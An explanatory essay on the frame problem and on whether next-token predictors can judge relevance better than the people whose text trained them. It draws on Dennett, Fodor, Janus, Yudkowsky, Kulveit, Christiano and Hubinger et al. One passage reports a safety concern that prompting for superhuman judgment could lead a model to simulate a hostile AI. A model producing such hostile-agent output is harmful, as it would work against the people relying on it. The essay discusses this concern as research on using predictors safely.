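# Can a language model trained to predict text judge what matters better than the people who wrote the text?

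## The frame problem, and what a language-model simulator is

A relevance judgment is a decision, stated or implied by an action, about which facts matter to a task and which can be ignored. Suppose someone has leftover soup in a saucepan and asks how many minutes the pan needs in the microwave. The answer depends on the amount of soup and the power of the microwave, but the saucepan is almost certainly metal, so the soup should be moved to another container first. The person asking didn't mention metal, so the listener has to pick out that fact from everything they know about soup, pans and kitchens that doesn't matter here.

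People now put questions like this to language models, programs that learn from an enormous amount of text to predict how a text continues. Such a program's ability to judge relevance comes at first from what people wrote. This raises the questions of whether it can judge relevance better than every writer it learned from, and whether its judgments hold in situations that nobody has written about. The part about relevance goes back to 1969, when two researchers ran into a difficulty while trying to make machines reason in formal logic.

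### The frame problem

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes wanted a machine to deduce the results of its actions. For each action, they wrote a formula for what it changes. The difficulty was that they also had to specify what it leaves unchanged. In one of their examples, a person looks up a number in the telephone book and dials it. To prove that a conversation follows, they had to add the assumption that a person who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number.

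*The Frame Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a simpler case. Under one formula, painting an object gives it a certain colour, and under another, moving an object gives it a certain position. Someone paints a red object blue in the house and then moves it to the garden. Anyone would conclude that there is now a blue object in the garden, but classical logic yields only that the object is in the garden, because neither formula rules out that moving an object changes its colour. The obvious repair is to add "frame axioms", under which moving an object doesn't change its colour and painting it doesn't change its position. With M actions and N properties, this takes almost M × N axioms, so a modest world of 100 actions and 1,000 properties needs close to 100,000.

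A better approach would be a default rule, the "common sense law of inertia", that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary. Classical logic doesn't allow such a rule, because a new premise can add conclusions but never remove one. The conclusion that an object kept its color, for example, has to be withdrawn if we learn that the object went into a pot of paint. Logicians spent much of the following decades building systems that allow conclusions to be withdrawn, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this narrow form of the problem is more or less solved.

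Philosophers had meanwhile found a larger problem behind it. In *Cognitive Wheels*, Dennett describes a robot whose spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. The robot pulls the wagon out of the room, but the bomb is also on the wagon. The robot has that fact in its memory but fails to infer that the bomb will come out with the battery. Its designers build a second robot that deduces the side effects of its plans. The bomb explodes just after this robot has proved that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. A third robot labels each implication as relevant or irrelevant, and its bomb explodes while it is still adding to a list of thousands of implications to ignore.

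Dennett concludes that an intelligent agent must be designed so that it "genuinely ignores most of what it knows" and works with a well-chosen part of its knowledge without first checking all the rest. More knowledge would not have saved the robots. Dennett imagines that the deducing robot has the correct probability for every effect of its action: 0.7864 that the wheels will make a noise, 0.999996 that the room will contain no live elephants, 0.997 that the bomb will stay on the wagon. The robot still has to find the last of these in time. Likewise, a language model stores a great many facts, but that does not guarantee that it will use the right one when it is needed.

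Jerry Fodor gave the frame problem its widest form. Fodor (1985), in *Precis of The Modularity of Mind*, contrasts perception with thought. Perception uses restricted information, which is why the two lines of the Müller-Lyer illusion still look unequal to someone who knows they are the same length. Thought can combine information from any domain with information from any other, and Fodor held that nobody understood how. Dietrich and Fields (1995), in *The role of the frame problem in Fodor's modularity thesis*, trace how Fodor turned the technical puzzle of 1969 into the problem of how the mind works. They quote his slogan "our botany constrains our astronomy", which expresses the idea that any established fact may bear on any hypothesis.

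Telling a machine to consider only the facts relevant to its task does not solve the problem, because which facts are relevant depends on the task. When a robot takes a cup out of a cupboard, it matters that the cup is ready to fill if the robot is making tea, but that the shelf under the cup is exposed if it is cleaning the cupboard. A programmer could list which facts count in which context, but the robot would then have to recognise the context, and it can do so only from features it has already picked out as relevant. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this a regress of contexts. Fast retrieval does not help either. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins in a fraction of a second, but something must first determine that bananas and mandolins are relevant.

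Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, describes the wide problem as the difficulty of explaining how non-magical systems can think and act in ways that are sensitive to what is relevant in a given context. This wide sense is the one that concerns language models. Some people disliked the widening. Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, calls the philosophers' objections only superficially related to the original difficulty, and Hayes retorted that "Fodor doesn't know the frame problem from a bunch of bananas".

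Sperber and Wilson (1996) make that retort in *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory*, but their more useful objection is to Fodor's view that rational thought uses all the relevant evidence available. They answer that nobody's thought does. In their example, a host decides to cook osso bucco for Granny because she likes Italian food, raves about a restaurant that specialises in the dish, and has complained of always getting kedgeree. The choice is reasonable, but the host never thinks of her remark that good veal is no longer to be had. On their account, people weigh the effect of a piece of information on their beliefs against the effort of processing it, start with what comes easily to mind, and stop when further thought yields too little. Dennett also grants that clever people overlook large flaws in their plans that seem obvious afterwards. The people who wrote the training text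 were therefore fallible judges of relevance, and there is room to do better than they did.

One early remedy resembles what a language model might be doing. Marvin Minsky and Roger Schank proposed giving a machine a large stock of stereotyped situations, each with its usual features and surprises. Dennett thought such machines did well when the world matched the stereotypes, but otherwise behaved like insects carrying on with a fixed routine. He thought people have a deeper understanding to fall back on. A language model's training text covers far more stereotyped situations than any programmer could write out by hand, but it is harder to say how much understanding the model has beyond them.

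### Next-word prediction and the simulator

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training runs through existing text and adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. The penalty at each step is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that token. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.7 if *p* was one half and about 4.6 if *p* was one in a hundred, so the model is penalized much more for being confidently wrong than for being uncertain. A model that has had only this training is called a base model.

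To produce text, a program draws one token from the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. Before each draw, the program adjusts the probabilities using a setting called temperature (*T*), raising each one to the power 1/*T* and rescaling the results to sum to one. Suppose three possible answers have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At a temperature of 1, the program gives them in those proportions. At 0.5, the proportions become roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and near 0 the program gives the most likely answer every time. If the three probabilities match the shares of writers who would give each answer, a temperature of 1 reproduces the spread of opinion, including mistakes, while a temperature near 0 gives only the most common opinion.

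In 2022 the pseudonymous writer Janus proposed that a model of this sort is best understood as a simulator, and compared it to the laws of physics. Those laws govern how any situation develops, whether it involves a nurse, a thief or a falling rock, but they are a different kind of thing from the nurse or the thief and don't have either one's goals. On this account, a base model has learned something like a law for how texts develop. The writers and characters whose words it produces are simulated agents, which Janus calls "simulacra", and the opening text determines which of them appear.

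Two consequences matter for relevance. The first is that the model may have no goals of its own. In a crime story, it writes the lines of both the detective and the murderer, and it will write a scene in which either one fails as readily as a scene in which either one succeeds. Janus attributes this to prediction training, which compares each of the model's guesses with existing text and never scores the results of actions the model takes. Janus therefore sees no reason for this training to give the model preferences about outcomes, and argues that a predictor can simulate agents with any goal and any degree of skill, up to the limit of the predictor's own power. A simulator might thus track what matters to many people without anything mattering to it. Philosophers disagree about whether that is enough to judge relevance or whether doing so requires concerns of one's own.

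A bad answer may also reflect the agent being simulated rather than the limit of the simulator. Training on prediction rewards realistic continuations, and the realistic continuation of a careless writer's text is careless. If the text so far reads like the work of someone who would put the saucepan in the microwave, a good predictor should give that continuation a high probability, even if it would have mentioned the metal after a different opening. Janus remarks that when a student fails an exam, nobody concludes that the laws of physics haven't mastered the course. Janus also cites a user who got the right answer from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, by telling it to simulate a very clever version of itself. That is only one anecdote, but it illustrates the difference between the agent and the simulator.

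Janus expects that limit to lie above the ability of any single writer, since the model learns from all of them together. This is disputed, partly over whether a model must predict its writers or only produce text that could pass for theirs. Janus also cautions that a page of text leaves out most of what led its writer to write it, and that several different "laws" may fit the training text equally well but give different predictions for cases outside it.

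The models that people use in 2026 are base models that developers have trained further, on people's ratings of their answers and above all by reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that succeed, such as a program that passes its tests. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own output by what it achieves, so Janus's argument about goals no longer applies as it stands. Some who favour the simulator view reply that the model is still simulating, and that the further training only settles which character appears, namely a helpful assistant. But reinforcement learning can also reward a successful move that no writer would have made. "Simulator" therefore only partly describes a current model, and when such a model shows good judgment, learning to predict text may not be the reason.

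*Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (Oka, 2025) tested 13 language models on the frame problem. Each model received ten facts about a city, including mimosa in bloom, free ice cream at a shopping mall and an apartment building that might collapse at any moment. It had to say which facts affected the choice of a route to the library, then revise the route after being told that a path was closed. Several commercial models, all since superseded, scored consistently well. However, the prompt contained every fact they needed, and sorting ten listed facts is much easier than thinking of a relevant fact, such as the saucepan's metal, without a list.

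### Three standards for exceeding the writers

The "writers" of the training text include research teams, instruments that keep logs, and other programs, from chess engines to earlier language models. This makes it harder for a model to judge what matters better than the writers do. Sperber and Wilson suggest that lasting collective efforts such as science come closer to Fodor's ideal of rationality than any individual does, so a paper that many colleagues have corrected may show better judgment than any one of its authors has. An instrument's log can also contain a decisive fact that no person ever singled out, although somebody chose what the instrument would measure.

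The claim that a model could "exceed any agent in its training data" may then mean any of three things:

- The model beats every writer's average over many cases.
- The model beats the best writer on a given case.
- The model is right on a case that no writer has faced.

A model can beat every writer's average without beating the best writer on any single case. Suppose three vets each write up the same 100 lame horses. Each vet finds the deciding fact for 70 horses, and at least one vet finds it for 95. A model working from the same notes finds it for 80, more than any one vet. But if those 80 are all among the 95, some vet was right every time the model was, and for the other 15 a vet found the fact that the model missed. When answers are simply right or wrong, the model can beat the best vet only on the five horses for which no vet found the fact.

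Now a horse arrives that was lamed by a new kind of rubber floor in its stable, and nobody has ever written about such floors. The score of 80 is a poor guide to what the model will do. It may generate a question about the floor, or it may go through shoes and tendons as the vets always did. It is also hard to tell in advance how new a case is, because every horse differs from the last in some respect and, as Dietrich and Fields observe, people can rarely tell which differences are relevant until afterwards.

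## The argument that predicting text takes more judgment than writing it

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that predicting text can take far more ability than writing it. (GPT is OpenAI's name for its line of language models.) An imitator only has to produce text that could pass for a writer's, while a predictor has to give a high probability to the word the writer actually used. He argues that people confuse these two tasks when they assume that a model trained on human writing can't become more capable than the humans who wrote it. If that common assumption were right, the model couldn't work out what is wrong with the horse lamed by a new kind of floor, because no vet has.

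### Texts that are easier to write than to predict

Yudkowsky's first example is a web page where each line gives a product and then its two prime factors, such as 8,633, 89, 97. Whoever wrote that line picked 89 and 97 and multiplied them. A predictor works from left to right, so it has to factor 8,633 to predict the other two numbers. Multiplying stays easy as the primes get longer, but factoring becomes so hard that Yudkowsky did not expect any GPT to manage it.

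The second case uses a hash function, which scrambles text into a string of fixed length. Computing the string is quick, but recovering the text from it is practically impossible if the hash function is good. Suppose a page lists each hash followed by the text it came from. An imitator can invent a convincing page by choosing the texts first and then computing their hashes, but a predictor that has seen only the hash would have to reverse the function to predict the text. One commenter had met skilled Google engineers who believed that models must stop at human level because the internet is at human level, and who changed their minds when they heard this example.

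The contrast depends on the imitator being free to make up the whole page. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who replied to the post, points out that completing a given text convincingly is even harder than predicting it. An imitator that starts from somebody else's hash has to find the matching text, just as a predictor does.

These two cases show only that a text can be easy to write and hard to predict, and nobody needs a language model to crack codes. Scientific papers are a more everyday example. People who report a drug trial can give patients the drug and write down what happens, so they don't have to predict the result. A model that has read only the introduction and methods has to work out what the drug will do, and researchers have since measured how well models can do this. News stories are similar. Yudkowsky credits Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, with the general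 idea that learning to predict text means learning to predict the processes that produced it.

An earlier post, *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?*, makes the same point with chess. Suppose the training text includes many games played by Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any person. A person may have typed in the moves, but predicting them well takes chess skill at Stockfish's level. The post suggests imagining that "the entire universe" wrote the internet and that humans are only the part of it that touches the keyboard. But Stockfish is one of the writers, so this example shows only how a model could surpass the human ones. The drug trial shows how a model could surpass all the writers, because none of them knew the result until the patients had taken the drug.

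People also make errors when they write, and a predictor has to predict those errors. Yudkowsky compares it to an actress who knows someone so well that she can guess which mistakes they will make and reproduce them on stage. Her performance is full of errors, but she is not as error-prone as the person she plays. The model also has less time than a writer, who may spend days on a passage. It has to predict each word in a single pass through its layers, which Yudkowsky put at perhaps 200 steps for GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time.

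The training penalty described earlier makes the argument more exact. Averaged over a large amount of text, a model's penalty is the sum of two parts:

average penalty = unpredictability of the text + the model's shortfall

Even a predictor that drew every possible inference from the preceding words would incur the first part of the penalty. The second part is the extra penalty a model incurs by falling short of that predictor. Neither part depends on how well the writer can predict. A model that already predicts as well as the best human can therefore still lower its penalty by improving. Yudkowsky's cases don't settle whether training will produce that improvement.

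### The accident report

The argument applies to judging relevance whenever a text reveals which facts turned out to matter. Take an imaginary report on a light aircraft that lost power just after take-off. The opening pages give forty facts, including the pilot's age, the weight of the luggage and the date of the last oil change. They also mention that the plane had stood outdoors through four days of rain and that a mechanic had noticed a worn seal on the fuel cap. The report later gives the cause as water in the fuel.

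The investigators found the water by opening the carburettor, so they didn't have to pick the rain and the seal out of forty facts. A predictor can't examine the wreck, so it has to connect the rain with the seal, and set aside the other thirty-eight facts, before it reaches the word "water". If it can't choose between five common causes of engine failure, it gives "water" a probability of 0.2 and receives a penalty of 1.61. If it makes the connection and raises the probability to 0.7, the penalty falls to 0.36. Training therefore rewards a judgment of relevance that the investigators never had to make, even though nobody labelled the rain as relevant.

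*The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2026) gives a medical version of this argument, which it credits to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Doctors write case histories of patients with a new disease that they don't understand. One doctor records that a man who farms bats came in with a cough and later developed a fever. A weak model may predict the fever simply because coughs and fevers often appear together in text. The post argues that, to keep improving, a model eventually needs something like a theory of the disease, even though the doctors whose notes it learned from had none.

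The medical case is a better test of a predictor's own judgment than the accident report in one respect. Accident investigators write their opening pages after they know the cause, so their mention of a worn seal suggests that it matters. A predictor can reach the right answer by relying on the investigators' judgment of what is relevant. A doctor who writes notes day by day doesn't yet know how the illness will go and so gives fewer hints, though the notes still include the bats only because somebody decided they were worth recording.

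### Whether a trained model gets there

Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, accepts that the prediction task can reward more than human ability, but thinks we can infer little from this about what a model will learn. People would gain a great deal by predicting winning lottery numbers, and some try, but we can't infer their ability from the size of the prize. In Kulveit's view, a model's real problem is "cognitive economy", or how to allocate a fixed amount of computation so as to reduce its errors most.

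Kulveit disputes an example that Yudkowsky thought might be the simplest of all. Someone asked to make up random words says "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo". Yudkowsky imagines a mind that has read this person's entire social media history and gives "mongo" a probability of 20% after hearing the first three words. Predicting the word this well would take extraordinary insight, even though the speaker invented it without effort. Kulveit replies that such a mind would be far beyond anything we can usefully reason about, and that a smart predictor with limited resources would notice that the words were random and direct its effort elsewhere.

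In the accident report, connecting the rain to the seal lowers the penalty by 1.25 on a single word. Averaged over a report of 20,000 words, that is a gain of about 0.00006 per word. A model might gain more by learning how the agency punctuates its headings. Another commenter cites a sentence that begins "It was a rainy day in Nairobi, the capital of". People care whether the model knows the country, but training gives just as much weight to predicting "rainy" and "capital".

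In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, a study of how to use predictors safely, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) recognise this problem but expect it to shrink. Details such as formatting and choice of synonyms are comparatively easy to learn, so once a model has mastered them, more of its capacity should go to harder matters. They also observe that a predictor with limited capacity has to be selective. It can't model the whole world to predict what will appear on a research forum tomorrow, so it has to concentrate on the parts that bear directly on the forum. Dennett's robots failed because they lacked this selectiveness. But the facts that help to predict a crash report don't always bear on the crash. If an agency blames the pilot whenever it is short of money, its budget helps to predict what the report will say, even though it has nothing to do with why the engine failed.

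Limited resources also weaken the comparison with the actress. Kulveit divides human errors into systematic and random ones. Random errors are unpredictable to any realistic mind, so no model can remove the part of the penalty they cause. Systematic errors are predictable, but often the simplest way to predict them is to reproduce the reasoning that led to them. A model might therefore learn only the character's faulty reasoning, whereas the actress knows better than the character she plays.

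Errors that writers share are a serious difficulty for judging relevance. Random lapses of attention can cancel out when a model learns from many writers, as proofs about pooled writers show, but shared errors do not cancel. If investigators never thought to examine fuel caps or test for water, they would report crashes caused by water in the fuel as having unknown causes, and a model would predict those reports best by expecting "unknown". Training corrects a shared error only if evidence of the truth gets into the text somehow, for example because one investigator happened to open the carburettor.

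Christiano makes a related point with a variant of rock-paper-scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, but only in encrypted form. Playing perfectly would require breaking the encryption, which is in one sense harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. But a player who ignores the message and picks at random will still win a third of the time. If a trained model also wins a third of its games, we learn nothing interesting about it from the difficulty of perfect play. Christiano thinks that predicting text as well as GPT-4 did is probably much easier than matching humans at what they do, even though predicting it perfectly would be far harder.

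Others complained that Yudkowsky had given no reason to think any realistic model could become so good at prediction, and that the burden of proof was on him. A defender answered that Yudkowsky was only rebutting the claim that such models *cannot* surpass people because they learn from human text. Both descriptions of the post are accurate.

Evidence published since then shows that prediction was still improving. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) released OpenAI's record of how well its base models predict held-out text, measured by log-perplexity, the average penalty per token. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), log-perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to produce major results in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, the typical probability a model gave the correct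 token rose from about 37% to 47%. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that the penalty fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then.

So there was still shortfall to remove, and training has been removing it faster. That fits Yudkowsky's argument, but the test text came from OpenAI's own code, where relevance takes a rather special form. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that the sample was small and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, although Mowshowitz doubts this. Mowshowitz also quotes Yudkowsky's own response to the data, that nobody had predicted "which capabilities would fall where" on the scale. We therefore can't tell from a model's average penalty whether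 it would notice the worn seal.

### What "predictor" leaves open

The post ends by saying that GPTs are "not Imitators, nor Simulators, but Predictors". A commenter on the forum LessWrong called this a motte-and-bailey, meaning that Yudkowsky defends a modest claim, that the training task is a prediction task, and then asserts a bold one, that the trained model is a predictor *rather than* an imitator or a simulator. The argument hardly addresses the bold claim. The commenter thought *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* was the better post because it stops at the modest claim. That post explicitly leaves open whether a model would learn to play chess like Stockfish.

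Yudkowsky also calls it "naked mathematical truth" that the training task is harder than being a human. Kulveit objects that human brains also try to predict sensory input, which is just as unlimited a task. A physicist who analyses particle collisions, for instance, needs a model that predicts data from a huge, complicated machine. In Kulveit's view, people and GPTs differ in the data they predict and in their design and limits, so there is no general mathematical fact about which task is harder.

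In reply, Yudkowsky agreed that the model's task is not harder in principle than the tasks humans evolved to solve, if both had to be done perfectly. He said he had meant only to answer people who think that a system trained to imitate human text never needs abilities that humans lack. Someone else summarised the post as saying that text prediction still rewards greater ability after a model reaches human level, and Yudkowsky accepted a closely related reading as what he had intended. Kulveit had never disputed that claim. This narrower argument is sound, but it no longer supports the title.

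Scott Alexander's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* also distinguishes what a model is trained to do from how it does it. Evolution selected humans for survival and reproduction, but someone doing a sum isn't thinking about reproduction. Similarly, training scores a model on its predictions, but the calculations inside the trained model may look quite different. Alexander describes Anthropic's research into how its model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The model represents its position in the line as a point on a helix-like curve in six dimensions, and compares quantities by rotating such curves. This method would be hard to guess from the training task. Alexander was answering people who say that a "next-token predictor" can't really think, but his example is also a reason not to deduce *how* a model thinks from the fact that it predicts.

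Christiano asks a question that is still open. Does a model do its best thinking *in order to* predict what a human would say, or *by* predicting what a human would say? To test this, we could ask a model directly for the cause of the crash, then compare that answer with the one it reaches by writing out an investigator's reasoning step by step. If writing out the reasoning works better, some of the model's ability comes from copying human steps, and those steps work for the model for the same reason they work for people.

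The answer matters because the two routes have different weaknesses. A model that connects rain with engine failure in order to predict reports can learn a pattern that no investigator put into words. A model that finds the cause by writing out an investigator's reasoning will consider the same things investigators do, so it may make the same omissions. Christiano expected each method to work better in some cases, since models have absorbed a lot of unspoken knowledge about how events turn out. He expected copying human steps to be more useful for most economically valuable work. A model that predicted perfectly would have little use for the human steps, but Christiano thought AI would transform the world well before any model reached that point.

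### Having a judgment and displaying it

A base model that has learned to connect the rain with the seal may still leave both out of a crash report if the opening pages read like the work of an investigator who always blames the pilot. A wrong answer from a base model is therefore weak evidence that it lacks the right judgment.

The model's own output can make this worse. One commenter, summarising an argument by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, notes that a model treats the words it has just produced as though a human had written them. When the commenter asked ChatGPT in 2023 to analyse a chess game, it would write that the queen had been captured when it hadn't, then continue as if it had. Likewise, once a model has written that the pilot forgot to switch fuel tanks, the text it is continuing contains evidence that the writer overlooked the seal. Another commenter replied that people also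 make such mistakes and go back to correct them. Commenters disagreed about how well ChatGPT could do the same.

The obvious remedy is to prompt the model to predict a better writer. Hubinger and colleagues tried this on a version of GPT-3.5. They first gave it the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", which refers to the problem of making AI systems do what people want. The model wrote that there is no single solution, then discussed what one might involve. This is a reasonable prediction, since a document with that title probably wouldn't contain a solution. When they labelled the same heading as a technical report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a respected research group, the model wrote that the report "presents a full solution".

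The second answer seems more like a real attempt, but the passage Hubinger and colleagues print only promises a solution and outlines the report. They acknowledge that they can't tell whether it was the best the model could do. The label also didn't seem to work on an earlier model trained only on prediction. Asking for the world's best accident investigator could likewise produce a confident tone and the same mistake about the pilot.

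A deeper problem arises when the requested writer would have to be wiser than anyone alive. Hubinger and colleagues point out that if nobody today could plausibly perform a task at a certain level, a model that predicts only present-day text won't perform at that level, even if it can. A commenter on the Stockfish post was more hopeful, and thought a valid proof might conceivably follow if a model were given the words "Here is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that has been verified extensively:" while that famous conjecture about prime numbers was still unproved. But a predictor has to account for where such a text would come from, and it is often more likely to be a joke or a piece of fiction than a breakthrough. For the same reason, Hubinger and colleagues worry that a model might treat "The Definitive Alignment Textbook" as the title of an April Fools' post.

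One way around this is to ask for a text from the future, when people may know more. GPT-3.5 seemed to treat such requests as present-day writing with a false date. An earlier version often judged newspaper articles dated after 2022 to be inauthentic. But it might reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same one dated 2100, so the evidence is unclear. Hubinger and colleagues suggest labelling every training document with its true date and source, so that a future date from a reliable source would be some evidence of when the text was written. They also suggest adding supporting evidence to the prompt, such as news coverage and expert endorsements, so that the model is less likely to treat the text as fiction.

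Another difficulty is that a prompt calling for exceptional judgment may lead a model to predict what another AI would write. In 1990, an exceptionally strong game of chess must have come from a great human player, but by 2022 it had almost certainly come from a computer. Hubinger and colleagues consider this dangerous because the imagined AI might be hostile, so they propose asking only for what humans could do. That limit still allows anything a group of highly capable people could accomplish under perfect conditions in, say, five years. A model that reached it would judge better than any single writer, and could do so on cases no writer had faced.

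Chess also provides the clearest dispute about whether a prompt can make a model outperform the people who wrote its training text. titotal, a pseudonymous commenter, argues that a very advanced GPT trained only on games between humans would become brilliant at modelling Magnus Carlsen, one of the strongest players in history. It would still lose badly to the chess engine Stockfish, because Stockfish is designed to play well, while the GPT is trained to play like a human. Tom Shlomi answers that texts often give the outcome before the events that led to it. If the training text names the winner before listing the moves, the model learns which moves go with winning. A good enough model could then play better than any human when given the prompt "This is a game which white wins". titotal granted that a future model might beat the best human this way, but said it would still be matching patterns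 in human games.

Accident reports often begin with a summary, so a model can learn which facts accompany a correct diagnosis. That would help it combine the habits of careful investigators. It would help much less with a cause that every investigator has missed, because no report would link that cause to the evidence for it.

Asking a model to reason step by step is a more modest way of asking for a wiser writer. According to Hubinger and colleagues, it suggests that the text comes from a good reasoner, and it also splits a hard prediction into several easier ones, which gives the model more computation to work with. They also recommend making increasingly demanding requests until the answers stop improving. This is a practical way to find out how much judgment a model has not been displaying, as long as somebody can recognise a better answer.

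Later training can also close the gap by rewarding a model for finding the right cause, regardless of who would have written it. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's models improved very little at prediction between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. He attributes nearly all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 to later training and to models that reason before they answer. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared downloadable reasoning models whose base models were equally good at prediction. Their scores on a broad index of capabilities still rose about half as fast as those of the best downloadable reasoning models overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. Ivanov isn't sure how far this applies to the leading companies' private models.

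People disagree about what later training contributes. Pachocki writes that today's many methods are mostly "harnessing" intelligence that comes from training a predictor, and Hubinger and colleagues guessed in 2023 that later training mainly directs abilities a model already has. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) instead describes reinforcement learning as the stage that teaches a model to solve science problems and write code. Ivanov's figures fit either account. If a model rewarded for diagnosing engine failures connects rain with worn seals, its base model may have already made that connection without reporting it, or the model may have learned it from the rewards.

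## The argument that relevance learned from text ends where the text ends

Training on prediction can reward a model for connecting facts that no writer connected, such as the rain and the worn seal on the fuel cap. Many philosophers and some biologists still think that judgment learned from text must fail in some cases. Some argue that facts matter only to a being with something at stake, some that writers leave out much of what mattered to them, and some that records of the past can't show which unusual fact will matter next. A single paper often combines these arguments, but they need to be separated because they call for different remedies. A model that lacks concerns might need something like a life of its own, one that lacks information only needs to be told more, and one that faces something new may need to run an experiment.

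### Nothing is at stake for a model

Dreyfus (2007), in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, traces the frame problem to a mistaken picture of the mind, in which a person takes in neutral facts and then works out which are important. Dreyfus followed the philosopher Martin Heidegger in holding that people rarely meet neutral facts. Someone who comes home cold doesn't list the features of the room and deduce that the heater matters. In Wheeler's summary of the diagnosis, the frame problem arises partly because researchers assume that internal representations guide intelligent behaviour. If so, storing more representations won't help. Dreyfus thought a machine would need a body much like ours, with our needs, pleasures and pains, before things could matter to it as they matter to us.

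The philosopher John Haugeland said more bluntly that computers "don't give a damn". According to *The Prospects for AI*, a set of lecture notes from Lancaster University, the reasoning is that some of what people say makes sense only to someone who can feel guilt, shame or embarrassment. To translate an embarrassing story into German, for instance, a translator has to understand what was embarrassing about it. Language models now translate such stories well. Either the models register the embarrassment in some useful sense, or a translator doesn't need to be capable of embarrassment to translate well.

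The argument from concern has three premises. A fact is relevant only in relation to a goal. A goal belongs to a being only if that being stands to gain or lose by it. A language model gains and loses nothing. Therefore, nothing is relevant *to* a model. When it points out that the saucepan is metal, it relies on the concerns of people who didn't want to ruin their microwaves. The model can judge relevance only because writers with concerns of their own did so first.

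Ishita (2026) gives a recent version of this argument in *The Ontic-Epistemic Distinction*. A bacterium treats a rising concentration of sugar as food, and it may die if it mistakes poison for food. A model that makes a false statement suffers nothing; at most, training adjusts its parameters. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) adds that an engineer decides what is relevant for a machine and fixes that decision in its training objective, whereas people who share a practice can dispute and revise what counts as relevant. On this view, a richer internal model of the world wouldn't help, because the task would still come from outside the machine.

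*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) describes a more practical role for concerns, as filters that make thinking manageable. With about 30 possible moves at each turn and 60 turns, a chess player faces 30⁶⁰, or roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸, sequences of moves. Nobody can examine them all, so a player who wants to win must ignore nearly all of them. But Stockfish is better than any human at choosing which moves to ignore, even though it has no stake in the game. The filter still needs a goal, but apparently somebody else can supply it.

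People often work towards other people's goals. An accountant can find the one invoice that matters to a client even though the accountant won't owe the tax. A defender of the argument can reply that the accountant has wanted and lost other things, and uses that experience to understand the client. That is a reasonable reply, but it changes the question to whether a system must have had concerns of its own to be able to track someone else's, which experiments can address.

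Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, answer a related objection, that a model's internal states have no meaning except the meaning people read into them. The usual illustration is someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, who can only go from one meaningless shape to another. They reply that an internal state can get its meaning from the history that shaped it, and that later training on people's ratings gives some models a suitable history by tying their states to things in the world. They argue that a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for a state to have this kind of meaning. They say they aren't claiming that models understand anything. Their reply could show that a model's state is about metal, but not that the metal matters to the model.

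### Whether an algorithm can frame its own problem

Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) go further in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, arguing that judging relevance isn't a computation at all. They build on the cognitive scientist John Vervaeke's idea of "relevance realization", the process by which a living being turns an ill-defined situation into a well-defined problem. They also use the statistician Leonard Savage's distinction between a "small world", such as a chess game, where the rules and possibilities are known, and the "large world" organisms live in, where nobody has listed what might matter. Even water presents different problems to different organisms. A single-celled paramecium has to drill through it as if it were syrup, while a porpoise hardly notices its thickness but has to deal with its flow.

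Jaeger and colleagues start from the premise that an algorithm needs a definite goal, a set of possible actions and a space of possibilities to search. Rules of thumb can shorten the search, but choosing one that suits the situation already requires a judgment of relevance. Nobody can list the relevant features in advance, since there may be no end to them and they share no common property. Using an algorithm to select them creates a new search problem, which needs its own space of possibilities, and so on without end, much as in Dreyfus's regress of contexts. Since organisms do act sensibly, Jaeger and colleagues conclude that organisms must frame their problems by some process that no algorithm can fully capture.

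This conclusion depends on the regress. Without it, the argument shows only that nobody can write down a complete theory of relevance, which most AI researchers would grant. But the regress starts only if selecting features always means searching through options, and a mechanism can respond to some features and not to others without searching. Jaeger and colleagues themselves describe a bacterium that swims towards sugar without intending to or knowing what it is doing. They call this an evolved habit, produced by trial and error over many generations, and count it as basic relevance realization.

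So the regress can stop at a mechanism that selection has built. Training also builds a mechanism, through many small corrections. A trained model that reads "saucepan" and "microwave" can raise the probability of "metal" without searching a list of facts about saucepans. A bacterium and a language model may differ in important ways, but the regress is not evidence of such a difference.

Jaeger and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. If a programmer gives an algorithm several frames and a rule for choosing among them, they say, the algorithm has one larger frame and still can't frame a problem for itself. They think the same holds for systems that learn without labelled examples. A language model's vocabulary of tokens and its number of adjustable values are indeed fixed before training, but this rules out very little, since tokens can express any fact that people can put into words.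 A limit on which facts the model can treat as relevant would be more serious. No programmer wrote such a limit, but the training text may have imposed one, and we can find out only by testing the model.

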